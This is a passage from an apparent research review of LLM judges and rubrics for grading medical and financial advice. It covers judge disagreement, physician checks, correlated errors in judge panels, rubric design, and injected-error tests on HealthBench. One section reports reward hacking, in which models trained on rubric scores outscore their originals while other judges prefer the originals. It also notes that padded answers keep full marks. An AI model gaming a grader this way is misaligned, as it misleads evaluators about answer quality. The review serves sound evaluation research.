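The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 592 of the standard answers as unsafe (49.3%) and 296 of the others (24.7%), a fall of 24.7 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers with the same rubric, the fall was 13.1 points. The two judges agreed on 67% of the 3,534 answers they both scored, including some from a side experiment, with a kappa of 0.19. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 answers that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet flagged 15 that GPT-5.4-nano did not.

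These figures imply that GPT-5.4-nano flagged about 39% of the answers and Sonnet about 7%, or roughly 250. Even if all of Sonnet's flags were in the main experiment, a fall of 13.1 points would mean a drop from about 17% to 4%. So the new prompt removed at least three quarters of the unsafe answers by Sonnet's count and half by GPT-5.4-nano's, although the fall in percentage points was smaller under Sonnet.

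The paper defines unsafe advice in two ways, which may explain some of the disagreement. In one part, definite advice is unsafe if it neither states uncertainty nor asks for the missing information. In another, omitting just one of these is enough to make it unsafe. The plain warfarin answer states that the patient's other medicines are unknown but doesn't ask about them, so it would be safe under the first definition and could be unsafe under the second.

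GPT-5.4-nano also flagged 64.0% of the standard answers to diagnostic cases with complete information, where the definition should rarely apply. Even without physician review, this suggests that it flagged far too many answers.

### What the physicians found

Three physicians rated samples of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them, or what the judges had decided. The first sample had 120 answers. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44% of them as unsafe, while a majority of the physicians flagged 6.7%.

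The second sample had 90 answers, including many that GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and Sonnet had passed. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of this sample. That physician had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the first sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of them. The other two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers that they could judge.

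Neither of the first two samples had enough unsafe answers to measure how many the main judge missed. The third sample therefore consisted of 72 answers to the kinds of question and prompt most likely to produce unsafe ones, chosen without reference to any judge's verdict. The physicians could judge 66 of these, and the majority called six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six, along with 27 of the 60 safe ones, so its sensitivity was 1.00 and its specificity 0.55.

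A judge like this can pick out answers for a person to check, although only 6 of its 33 flags here were right. Its flag rate is not an estimate of how often the advice is unsafe. Its perfect sensitivity is based on only six answers, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to 0.61.

Sonnet's sensitivity is still unknown because it had scored only one of the unsafe answers in the third sample. Reassuringly, none of the 46 disputed answers was found to be unsafe, but the true share of unsafe answers among disputed ones could still be about 6%. At that rate, Sonnet would have passed around 70 unsafe answers across all 1,147 disputed answers.

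### Was the judge rewarding section labels?

Answers to the evidence-sufficiency prompt had section labels such as "evidence missing", and a judge might give credit for the labels alone. To test this, Afrasyab wrote two control prompts with the same four labels but different instructions. Each row of the table covers 480 answers.

| Prompt | Same section labels? | Instruction | Flagged as unsafe |
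|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Answer accurately and safely | 46.7% |
| Neutral control | Yes | State whether the information is sufficient, then answer | 37.7% |
| Evidence-sufficiency | Yes | Avoid a definite answer if it isn't | 22.9% |
| Forced-answer control | Yes | Commit to a definite answer | 79.8% |

With the same labels, the unsafe rate ranged from 23% to 80%, so the judge was mostly responding to something other than the labels. The instruction to hold back accounts for 14.8 points of the improvement, the difference between the neutral control and the full prompt. The other 9.0 points came with the labels and the request to assess the information. The paper credits these points to structured reasoning, but the judge may also have rewarded the labels themselves, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

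The controls also don't show whether the judge was responding to cautious advice or to cautious wording, since the instruction to hold back could change both. In a review of answers that went from unsafe to safe, most asked for specific missing data or declined to diagnose, and vague hedging was rare. This is some evidence that the judge was responding to the advice.

The direction of the effect is therefore well supported. Both judges found an overall improvement. Two rewordings of the prompt produced falls of 29.4 and 28.1 points, compared with 29.4 for the original on the same questions. Two models also answered 40 questions five times under each prompt. The verdicts on a given question and prompt were unanimous only 68% of the time, but the overall improvement appeared in every run.

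The size of the effect is still uncertain. The usual correction for a judge's errors gives an impossible negative rate here because it assumes that GPT-5.4-nano flagged 45% of safe answers under both prompts, when it flagged only 24.7% of all answers under the new one. GPT-5.4-nano must therefore have raised fewer false alarms under the new prompt, which probably explains much of the measured fall, since the physicians considered few answers unsafe.

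The choice of judge can determine whether the new prompt appears to help or hurt a single model. In the side experiment, which changed one finding in each case to contradict the rest, Gemini scored lower with the new prompt when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and higher when Sonnet was. The average improvement across the four models was 19.3 points with GPT-5.4-nano and 5.5 with Sonnet.

### The cost in correct diagnoses

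A model could largely avoid unsafe overconfidence by never giving a diagnosis, so the study also looked at 330 pairs of answers to cases with enough information for a diagnosis. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% under the standard prompt to 50.3% under the new one, and the share of answers that declined to diagnose rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

| Model | Fall in answers flagged as unsafe (points) | Fall in correct diagnoses (points) |
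|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | 10 |

The overall loss of 30 points does not describe any of these models well. If each model counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points, so Gemini must have accounted for more than 40% of the pairs. GPT-5.5 became more cautious with almost no loss, while Gemini stopped answering most of the questions it could have answered. These losses also depend on a single judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and no physician checked its verdicts.

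Afrasyab concludes that the main judge is trustworthy for direction and ranking. The evidence for ranking is weaker, because the two judges' flag rates differed by 54 points for Gemini and by less than 5 for Grok. A comparison of those two models would therefore depend heavily on the judge.

### Changing the grader on a benchmark

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained a family of open medical models and graded them on HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B instead of the original grader, GPT-4.1. To see how the change of grader affected scores, they also graded gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with previously published scores. "Hard" and "Consensus" are subsets of HealthBench, and Consensus uses only 34 general criteria, such as those that apply to any emergency.

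| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (published by OpenAI) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma gave scores 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full benchmark and 11.6 higher on Hard, but 6.4 lower on Consensus. It was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the general ones. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't convert one grader's scores into another's.

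OpenAI's scores came from a separate set of answers, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers think the grader is responsible, because their run used the model's lowest reasoning setting and still scored higher on the full benchmark and Hard than OpenAI's run at the highest setting. Gemma's and Qwen's scores differed by 9.4, 15.8 and 5.9 points even though both graded the same answers. For comparison, medical training raised the score of the project's largest model by about 10 points on the full benchmark.

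Agreement with physicians doesn't establish which judge's score level is right. On the general criteria, Gemma matched physicians' verdicts slightly better than physicians matched one another (F1 scores of 0.698 and 0.672), even though its Consensus score was well below GPT-4.1's.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had judges choose between pairs of answers to 516 clinical questions. This avoids the problem of strict and lenient scoring, but the result still depended on the judge. The medically trained version of EuroLLM-9B won 34.2% of comparisons with the original version when Qwen3.8-27B was the judge, 50.5% with Gemma and 70.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. The training therefore appeared to make the model worse, make no difference or make it better, depending on the judge.

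These judges had looked about equally reliable beforehand, with kappas of 0.553, 0.583 and 0.522 against clinicians on 576 pairs where the clinicians had agreed unanimously. Unanimous pairs are probably easier than most, so these kappas may not show how the judges behave on close calls. Muse-Glimmer may also favour the trained models' style, because it uses the same chat format as the model that wrote their training answers. Clearer differences were more consistent across judges, and all three preferred the trained version of four of the six models.

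### The model that wrote the answer also matters

The size of a judge's errors can depend on which model wrote the answers. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, took 100 French medical questions with reference answers and had five small models answer each one. A physician decided whether each answer was equivalent to the reference, and several judges did the same. The table gives results for two of the judges, with the numbers of accepted answers calculated from the published precision and recall.

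| Model that wrote the 100 answers | Average length (characters) | Physician accepted | GPT-5.1 accepted | MedGemma-27B accepted | GPT-5.1's accuracy | MedGemma-27B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 1,620 | 37 | 22 | 65 | 71% | 66% |
| Gemma 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 10 | 48 | 75% | 67% |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,909 | 34 | 12 | 48 | 72% | 70% |
| Llama 13B, fine-tuned | 121 | 29 | 9 | 26 | 78% | 77% |
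| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned | 296 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 87% | 79% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy as a judge ranged from 71% to 87%, mostly because the share of wrong answers varied. A judge that rejected every answer would be 85% accurate on the fine-tuned Qwen model and 63% accurate on the original.

MedGemma-27B's performance as a judge depended more clearly on which model it was grading. It caught 133 of the 156 wrong answers from the two models that wrote briefly (85%), but only 118 of the 194 from the other three (61%). Length is a plausible reason, since a long answer is more likely to contain something that resembles the reference, but the models also differed in other ways.

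These errors distort comparisons between models. The physician accepted 22 more answers from the original Qwen model than from the fine-tuned one. The difference was 45 answers with MedGemma-27B as the judge and 12 with GPT-5.1.

The study also suggests that another judge, Qwen-80B, favoured answers from Qwen models, but the evidence is weak because GPT-5.1 and MedGemma-27B also had their highest F1 scores on the original Qwen model's answers. The labels are limited too, since one physician supplied all of them and a second checked only ten, agreeing on nine.

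### Why a panel of judges may not help

The usual remedy is to have several judges vote. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of answers. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The panel's error rate is about half that of a single judge, and with nine judges it falls to 2%.

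Now suppose that half of each judge's errors come from misconceptions shared by all the judges, such as the belief that a leveraged fund doubles the index's return over a year. Every judge is wrong on the same 10% of answers. On the remaining 90%, each judge is wrong independently one time in nine, which keeps its total error rate at 20%.

| Judges | Panel's error rate, independent errors | Panel's error rate, half the errors shared |
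|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Adding judges removes the independent errors, but it can't bring the rate below 10%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real panels lose in this way. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

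$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the sample deliberately included items that people disagreed on.

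Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three kinds of task and got only about two effective votes. In small panels, replacing one or two strong but similar judges with weaker, less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. However, the search for those replacements relied on human labels.

Asking the same model repeatedly improves accuracy only slightly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five raised a small model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent.

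Judges of different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning, on nine sets of human-labeled items, including HealthBench conversations. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent.

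When there are no human labels, panels are still useful because nobody knows which judge is best. In the *MeditronFO* project, a majority of three judges had a kappa of 0.564 with clinicians, close to the best member's 0.583 and better than the worst member's 0.522. But a vote can hide disagreement between judges. The panel rated the trained EuroLLM-9B level with its original version, although one judge strongly preferred the trained version and another strongly preferred the original. A vote can also overrule the better judge. Two more judges like GPT-5.4-nano would have outvoted Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers where the physicians agreed with Sonnet.

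Shared blind spots matter most when bad answers are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labeled about 7.5% of the feedback items invalid. Most judges caught fewer than a quarter of these, and 26% were missed by all 14. If each judge had independently caught one in five, only about 4% would have been missed by all 14.

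A simple majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items. Jain and colleagues also tried a "minority veto", which rejected an item if at least four judges called it invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid items and passed 95.5% of the valid ones, but they needed human labels to find the best threshold. Even a rule that rejected an item on a single vote would have missed the 26% of invalid items that no judge flagged.

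The judges were older models and the task was programming, so the figures may differ for medical advice. No comparable test of a panel against expert labels seems to exist for financial advice.

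## Can a better rubric make up for missing human labels?

A better rubric makes scores more consistent and helps a judge catch the errors the rubric covers. It can't show that those errors are the ones that matter, and a dangerous mistake that no criterion covers will often leave the score unchanged.

### Splitting a vague criterion

Suppose a rubric for the retiree's question about the leveraged fund has one criterion, "Explains the risks of the fund well", which graders score from 1 to 5. Each grader has to decide which risks count and how much explanation is enough. Someone who knows the product could replace this criterion with four yes/no items. The table applies them to the original answer to the retiree, and to the plain answer and the disclaimers from the discussion of risk awareness.

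| Item | Original answer | Plain answer | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the fund aims to double the index's return each day, not over longer periods | No | Yes | No |
| Warns that the retiree can lose money even when the index rises | No | Yes | No |
| States that the fund magnifies the index's falls | Yes | No | No |
| Tells the retiree to see an adviser before investing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

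The answers score 2, 3 and 1 out of 4, and the items show why. They also show that the plain answer never mentions that the fund magnifies falls, an omission that a grader with a favourable overall impression might have missed.

The items need to stay separate. If they were combined into one criterion, the original answer would score 0 if the criterion required "all of the following" and get full marks if it required "at least one of the following". Under HealthBench's grading prompt, which Flathers and colleagues reproduce, the judge should return "met" only if every part of a criterion is met.

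Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how bundled criteria affect scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinician conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. They split each bundled criterion into separate items, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. The rubric's structure is the likely cause, because a stricter or more lenient judge would have moved both sets of scores in the same direction.

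Across the whole benchmark, splitting every bundle lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. This doesn't show that splitting is better. A physician may have meant to give full marks for any one of several acceptable treatments, and no clinician judged which scores better reflected the quality of the answers.

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes the best-known comparison of yes/no items with rating scales. Researchers at Google broke broad ratings of answers about metabolic health into many yes/no questions, and raters agreed with each other more closely when they used these questions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers.

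The full list was too long for people to use, so the researchers kept only the questions relevant to each answer. This cut rating time by more than half and made the method faster than the rating scales, with the same gain in agreement. Gemini could also do the filtering. It matched the majority view of three medical experts on 77% of relevance decisions, and the gain in agreement held despite its mistakes.

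The researchers also had a model answer questions for 141 people with metabolic conditions, once with their full health data and once without key test results. Yes/no scores fell consistently when those results were missing, while rating-scale scores changed less and in inconsistent directions. However, an automated rater did this scoring, and the yes/no questions were designed with personal data in mind, so they were well suited to detecting this change.

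LLM judges also seem to do better with fewer options. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), models graded answers well when choosing between two options, but agreed less with the labels when there were three or five. On the five-option task, the model marked many irrelevant answers as "partially correct".

Closer agreement between raters is useful, but it is evidence of reliability, not validity. For example, raters would agree almost perfectly on whether an answer contains the word "risk", but we would learn very little about the advice from their scores.

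### General and case-specific criteria

A general rubric applies the same criteria to every answer, such as whether it is medically accurate. A case-specific rubric lists the facts that matter for one question. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, with one correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood in each pair. Three judges scored every answer with three rubrics. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance level.

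| Judge | 12 general criteria | About 8 criteria per question, in general terms | About 29 criteria per question, naming specific facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

Specific criteria helped the two weaker judges most, probably because the criteria supplied facts that those judges lacked. GPT-4.1 gained little overall, and did worse with the loosely tailored criteria than with the general ones. But on the hardest pairs, specific criteria raised its score from 0.641 to 0.792. Removing the criteria that checked particular medical facts lowered the score to 0.662, so the facts in the criteria mattered more than the number of criteria.

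This result makes generated rubrics look more effective than they would be if a model wrote the criteria from memory. The system that wrote the specific criteria had access to the research abstract behind each correct answer, so its rubrics worked much like reference answers.

Reusable criteria are a compromise that takes less work than writing new ones for every question. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) groups physicians' criteria from one part of HealthBench into 29 broader ones, and a model selects those that apply to each new question. For example, separate criteria about not inventing laboratory results and not altering a patient's details become one about staying faithful to the evidence. Two experts checked 500 of the groupings and agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.9). But broader criteria leave out details that the judge then has to supply. "Mentions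 important drug interactions" could apply to thousands of questions, but it doesn't specify that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen, and a judge without that information can't apply it properly.

Yang and colleagues used their criteria to train models, then tested those models with separate, human-written rubrics to avoid marking them by the standard they had trained on. Studies of generated rubrics have not always used separate criteria for training and testing.

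### Who writes the criteria?

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of case-specific rubrics. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. The rubrics score notes from Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, which funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

Each clinician compared three to five notes on the same consultation, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. An LLM then used the new rubric to score the best and worst notes three times each. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. This check sensibly ties each rubric to a clinician's judgment of real notes, a link that many rubrics lack.

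However, whether a rubric was accepted as valid depended partly on the same LLM that applies it. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and only 3,060 passed. A failed rubric may have been badly written, or it may have described good care in a way that this LLM couldn't apply. The study reports a median gap of 82.9 points between the best and worst notes as evidence that the rubrics work, but the acceptance rule guaranteed some gap. A fairer test would compare how the rubrics and clinicians rank new notes, but no clinician ranked the notes used in the later comparisons.

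Those comparisons tested whether a model could write the rubrics instead of clinicians. OpenAI's o3 wrote one for each case, at a cost of about $0.02, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. The LLM scorer then used each rubric to rank ten notes per case, for seven versions of the scribe. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by Kendall's tau, the share of note pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that the rankings from two rubrics agree on the order of 71% of pairs.

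| Versions of the scribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the end, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, mostly because the clinicians' rubrics had come to agree less. On average, agreement between clinicians started 0.14 higher than agreement between o3 and a clinician, and ended 0.03 lower. About two thirds of that change came from the drop in agreement between clinicians. The later notes had median scores of around 95%, which left little difference to rank them by.

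Shah and colleagues recognise this ceiling effect but also credit improvement in the generated rubrics. That seems doubtful, because o3 produced only one rubric per case, and the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed. The result supports using generated rubrics for cheap, frequent checks on a system that clinicians have already examined, but not leaving clinicians out altogether.

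A harder test is whether generated rubrics include the same requirements as physicians' rubrics. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches medical websites, extracts facts, identifies the user's needs, and then drafts and revises a rubric. They compared its rubrics with the physicians' for 254 HealthBench conversations.

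| Source of the rubric | Share of physicians' requirements it covered | Share of its own requirements that matched the physicians' |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 4.2% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, in one step | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o, in one step | 40.8% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with search and revision | 50.2% | 29.2% |

The full system did much better than the same model working in one step, but it still missed half of the physicians' requirements. On a set of Chinese medical questions, it covered 31.9% of them. About 70% of the system's own requirements had no counterpart in the physicians' rubrics. Some of these may be useful points the physicians overlooked and others may be irrelevant, but nobody checked. An LLM was used to match the two sets of requirements, so the 50% figure depends on how accurately it matched them.

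Chen and colleagues then tested whether the rubrics helped a judge notice errors. GPT-4.1 made one clinically important change to a good answer, such as removing a drug warning, then compared the original with the altered copy. With the generated rubrics, the original scored higher in 38.2% of pairs and the rest were ties. Without a rubric, the original scored higher in 18.5%. The rubrics roughly doubled the number of errors caught, but the judge still missed most of them.

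The study reports a much higher AUC of 0.977 for the generated rubrics, but this apparently doesn't count ties as half. Counting them that way would give 0.382 + 0.618/2, or 0.69. Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 both created the errors and looked for them, so the test includes only the kinds of error that GPT-4.1 can generate.

Models are not yet reliable enough to check rubrics, either. *RIFT*, by Qi, Dickens and colleagues, lists eight ways a rubric can fail, including vague wording, bundled requirements and missing criteria. When Dixit and Hosseini had five LLM judges look for these flaws in HealthBench Professional, the share of criteria each judge called bundled ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. Average kappas between the judges were only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the flaw. The same models agreed well when applying the criteria to answers (0.74 to 0.88), so agreement on scores doesn't show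 that the rubric is sound.

### Does the judge follow the rubric?

Even a good rubric is of little use if the judge's verdict doesn't depend on it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tested whether it does by reversing the criterion while keeping the answer the same, using answers from the models Gemma and LLaMA to 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The verdict should change every time, because an answer that meets a criterion should fail the opposite one. It changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

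These seemingly damning figures may not apply to other judges, because the study tested only one, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024. The study therefore has little support for its claim that model capacity is not the problem.

The reversed criteria may also have been faulty. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, although the researchers inspected them by hand. In most of the failures, the judge returned "not met" for both the original and reversed criteria (82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA), which can be correct. For example, the strict opposite of "Names bleeding as the risk" is "Does not name bleeding as the risk", and every answer meets exactly one of the two. But a model might instead write "States that there is no risk of bleeding". The original warfarin answer never mentions bleeding, so a judge would be right to return "not met" for both this version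 and the criterion it was meant to reverse.

A companion test reversed the answers instead of the criteria. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer to meet the criterion and another to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time, so this judge was only somewhat better than chance. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but this test doesn't require pairs of criteria that are true opposites, so it is probably the better evidence against this judge.

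Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%. Some of this is expected, since many answers will recommend seeing a doctor and few will list the signs of internal bleeding. Still, it means a classifier can often agree with a judge without reading any answers.

The way criteria are presented can affect even stronger judges. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on HealthBench criteria when a judge received them one at a time and all together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36% of answers. The second figure is lower because a single changed verdict prevents a full match. If an answer had ten criteria and verdicts changed independently, all ten would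 match about 30% of the time ($0.887^{10}$). Repeating an identical evaluation gave at least 98% agreement, so random variation explains little of the difference. HealthBench's standard procedure avoids the problem by sending one criterion at a time, which takes more calls to the judge.

The wording and order of a rubric's criteria can also affect how well a model's scores match human ones. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the criteria in several rubrics for student essays, summaries and short descriptions of data. Separately, they paraphrased the rubrics without changing their meaning. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human scores tended to shift more when it worked directly from the rubric than when it used the researchers' method, RULERS. The differences were smaller for short, simple rubrics.

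RULERS converts a rubric into a fixed checklist, requires the judge to cite evidence from the text, and adjusts the results to match how people use the scale. On one set of essays, it raised GPT-4o-mini's weighted kappa with human scores from 0.46 to 0.71. But the adjustment uses 200 human-scored examples, which an evaluation without human labels doesn't have. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that their method will preserve any flaws in the original rubric.

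### Damaging answers on purpose

Researchers can test a judge and its rubric without human labels by making an answer worse and checking whether its score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness* (ICML 2026) for HealthBench and for WildBench, a set of general questions, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences, or adding irrelevant ones.

Scores fell sharply when sentences were reversed, which suggests that not all judges are as unresponsive as Qwen2.5-7B. Irrelevant text had much less effect. Scores often did not drop by even a quarter until it affected more than 35% of the sentences.

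The rubrics themselves probably explain much of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies about 76% of HealthBench criteria as rewarding an answer for containing something. A padded answer still contains it, so the judge can apply every criterion correctly and give the same score as it would without the padding.

An answer could earn full marks for naming the risk of bleeding even if the warning came after ten paragraphs on the history of warfarin, but patients who stop reading before then may be worse off. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) instructs physicians to treat an answer as problematic if it is so long that the patient is unlikely to reach a critical point at the end.

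These tests work without labels because the researchers already know which answer is worse. If the damaged answer scores as well as the original, the evaluation has failed. Passing is much weaker evidence. If a rubric gives points for disclaimers, for example, removing them from an answer would lower its score, so the rubric would pass a deletion test even if the advice were just as good without them. The test can confirm that the score responds to a change, but someone still has to decide whether that change should affect the score.

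Someone also has to confirm that the inserted errors matter. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, compare 117 pairs of answers. In each pair, a model had inserted an error into one answer. In 80.3% of their reviews, the reviewers thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They were unanimous about wrong doses but divided over invented citations. Without that check, a judge could lose marks for ignoring errors that many clinicians would also ignore.

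### Errors that nobody foresaw

Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if its clinicians listed that advice in the criteria for that question, even though there are almost limitless ways to give bad advice. This slightly overstates the problem, because HealthBench also has some general criteria. But the objection applies to any fixed rubric, including one written by excellent physicians.

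The warfarin rubric from the start of this discussion gives 4 points if the answer "offers paracetamol with a limit", without checking whether the limit is safe. If the model changed the limit from five tablets to fifteen, the answer would still score 12 out of 20, even though following it could cause liver damage. The four items for the leveraged fund have a similar gap. A model could add the false claim that "deposit insurance covers any losses" to the plain answer, which might persuade the retiree to invest, and the answer would still score 3 out of 4.

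Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench conversations and had another model, which could not see the rubric, make damaged copies by inserting one of 13 kinds of error into each. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,921 pairs of original and damaged answers using the physicians' criteria. Ties were the most common result. The original won 59.9% of the time when each tie counts as half a win, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Two newer judges also produced mostly ties on a similar set of pairs, so replacing the judge would not solve the problem.

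The original answer scored higher than the version with the error in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Rubrics often covered advice to wait when the patient needed care and treatments that contradict the evidence. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they caught least often, although every reviewer agreed that these could change a patient's care. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per conversation compared with 11 in HealthBench, the scores were close to chance at identifying the original answer.

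These results show that a high score is weak evidence that an answer is free of dangerous mistakes. They don't show how often real answers contain errors that a rubric misses, because the errors in the test were artificial. No comparable test seems to exist for financial advice, where a rubric could also miss a wrong fee, tax rate or withdrawal date.

Adding criteria to a rubric helps catch the errors that its writers anticipate. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 error types, the judge caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. However, the criteria described exactly what to look for, and the judge also flagged real studies as inventions, particularly those published after its training data ended.

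The gaps matter more when developers train a model to score well on the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a model before and after such training on 718 HealthBench cases. In 33% of them, the trained model's answer scored higher on the rubric, but most judges working without the rubric preferred the original model's answer. Those judges were also LLMs, so they may have been wrong, but the disagreement is a reason to have people read the answers.

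An automated fact-check can catch some of what a rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally, split the answers into claims, and searched the web for evidence. The check flagged the inserted error in about 78% of pairs. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so the flags could be false alarms or real mistakes by o3.

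Physicians who read answers without a fixed list of criteria can notice errors that no rubric anticipated. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to 222 patient questions and could mark anything unsafe. Their instructions gave the example of a chatbot recommending salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby. Few people writing a rubric about a sick newborn would think to mention broth. However, only one physician reviewed each question, and another might have disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

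## How far do experts agree with one another?

Physicians mostly agree on whether a chatbot's answer is correct, but they agree much less on whether it communicates the risks. There is almost no evidence on how much finance professionals agree. Agreement matters because an evaluation with human labels from only one expert can't show how much the labels would change with another.

### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

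The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, which includes physicians' verdicts on chatbot answers as a check on the grading model. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Each verdict is "met" or "not met" for one criterion applied to one answer. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

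The physicians gave a verdict of "met" 77% of the time. Two people giving verdicts at random in that proportion would disagree on 35.4% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Almost every case had exactly two physicians, so these figures imply a kappa of about 0.36.

The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the variation in verdicts by source.

| Source | Share of the variation | What it means |
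|---|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others on everything |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet than others |
| The rest | 81.8% | Whatever depends on the particular case |

The model divides up the variation in verdicts, not the disagreement between physicians, so the last row does not mean that 81.8% of the disagreement comes from the case. If one answer warns of bleeding and another doesn't, two physicians who agree perfectly will both return "met" for the first and "not met" for the second. The 81.8% also includes such differences between answers, because the model has no separate term for them.

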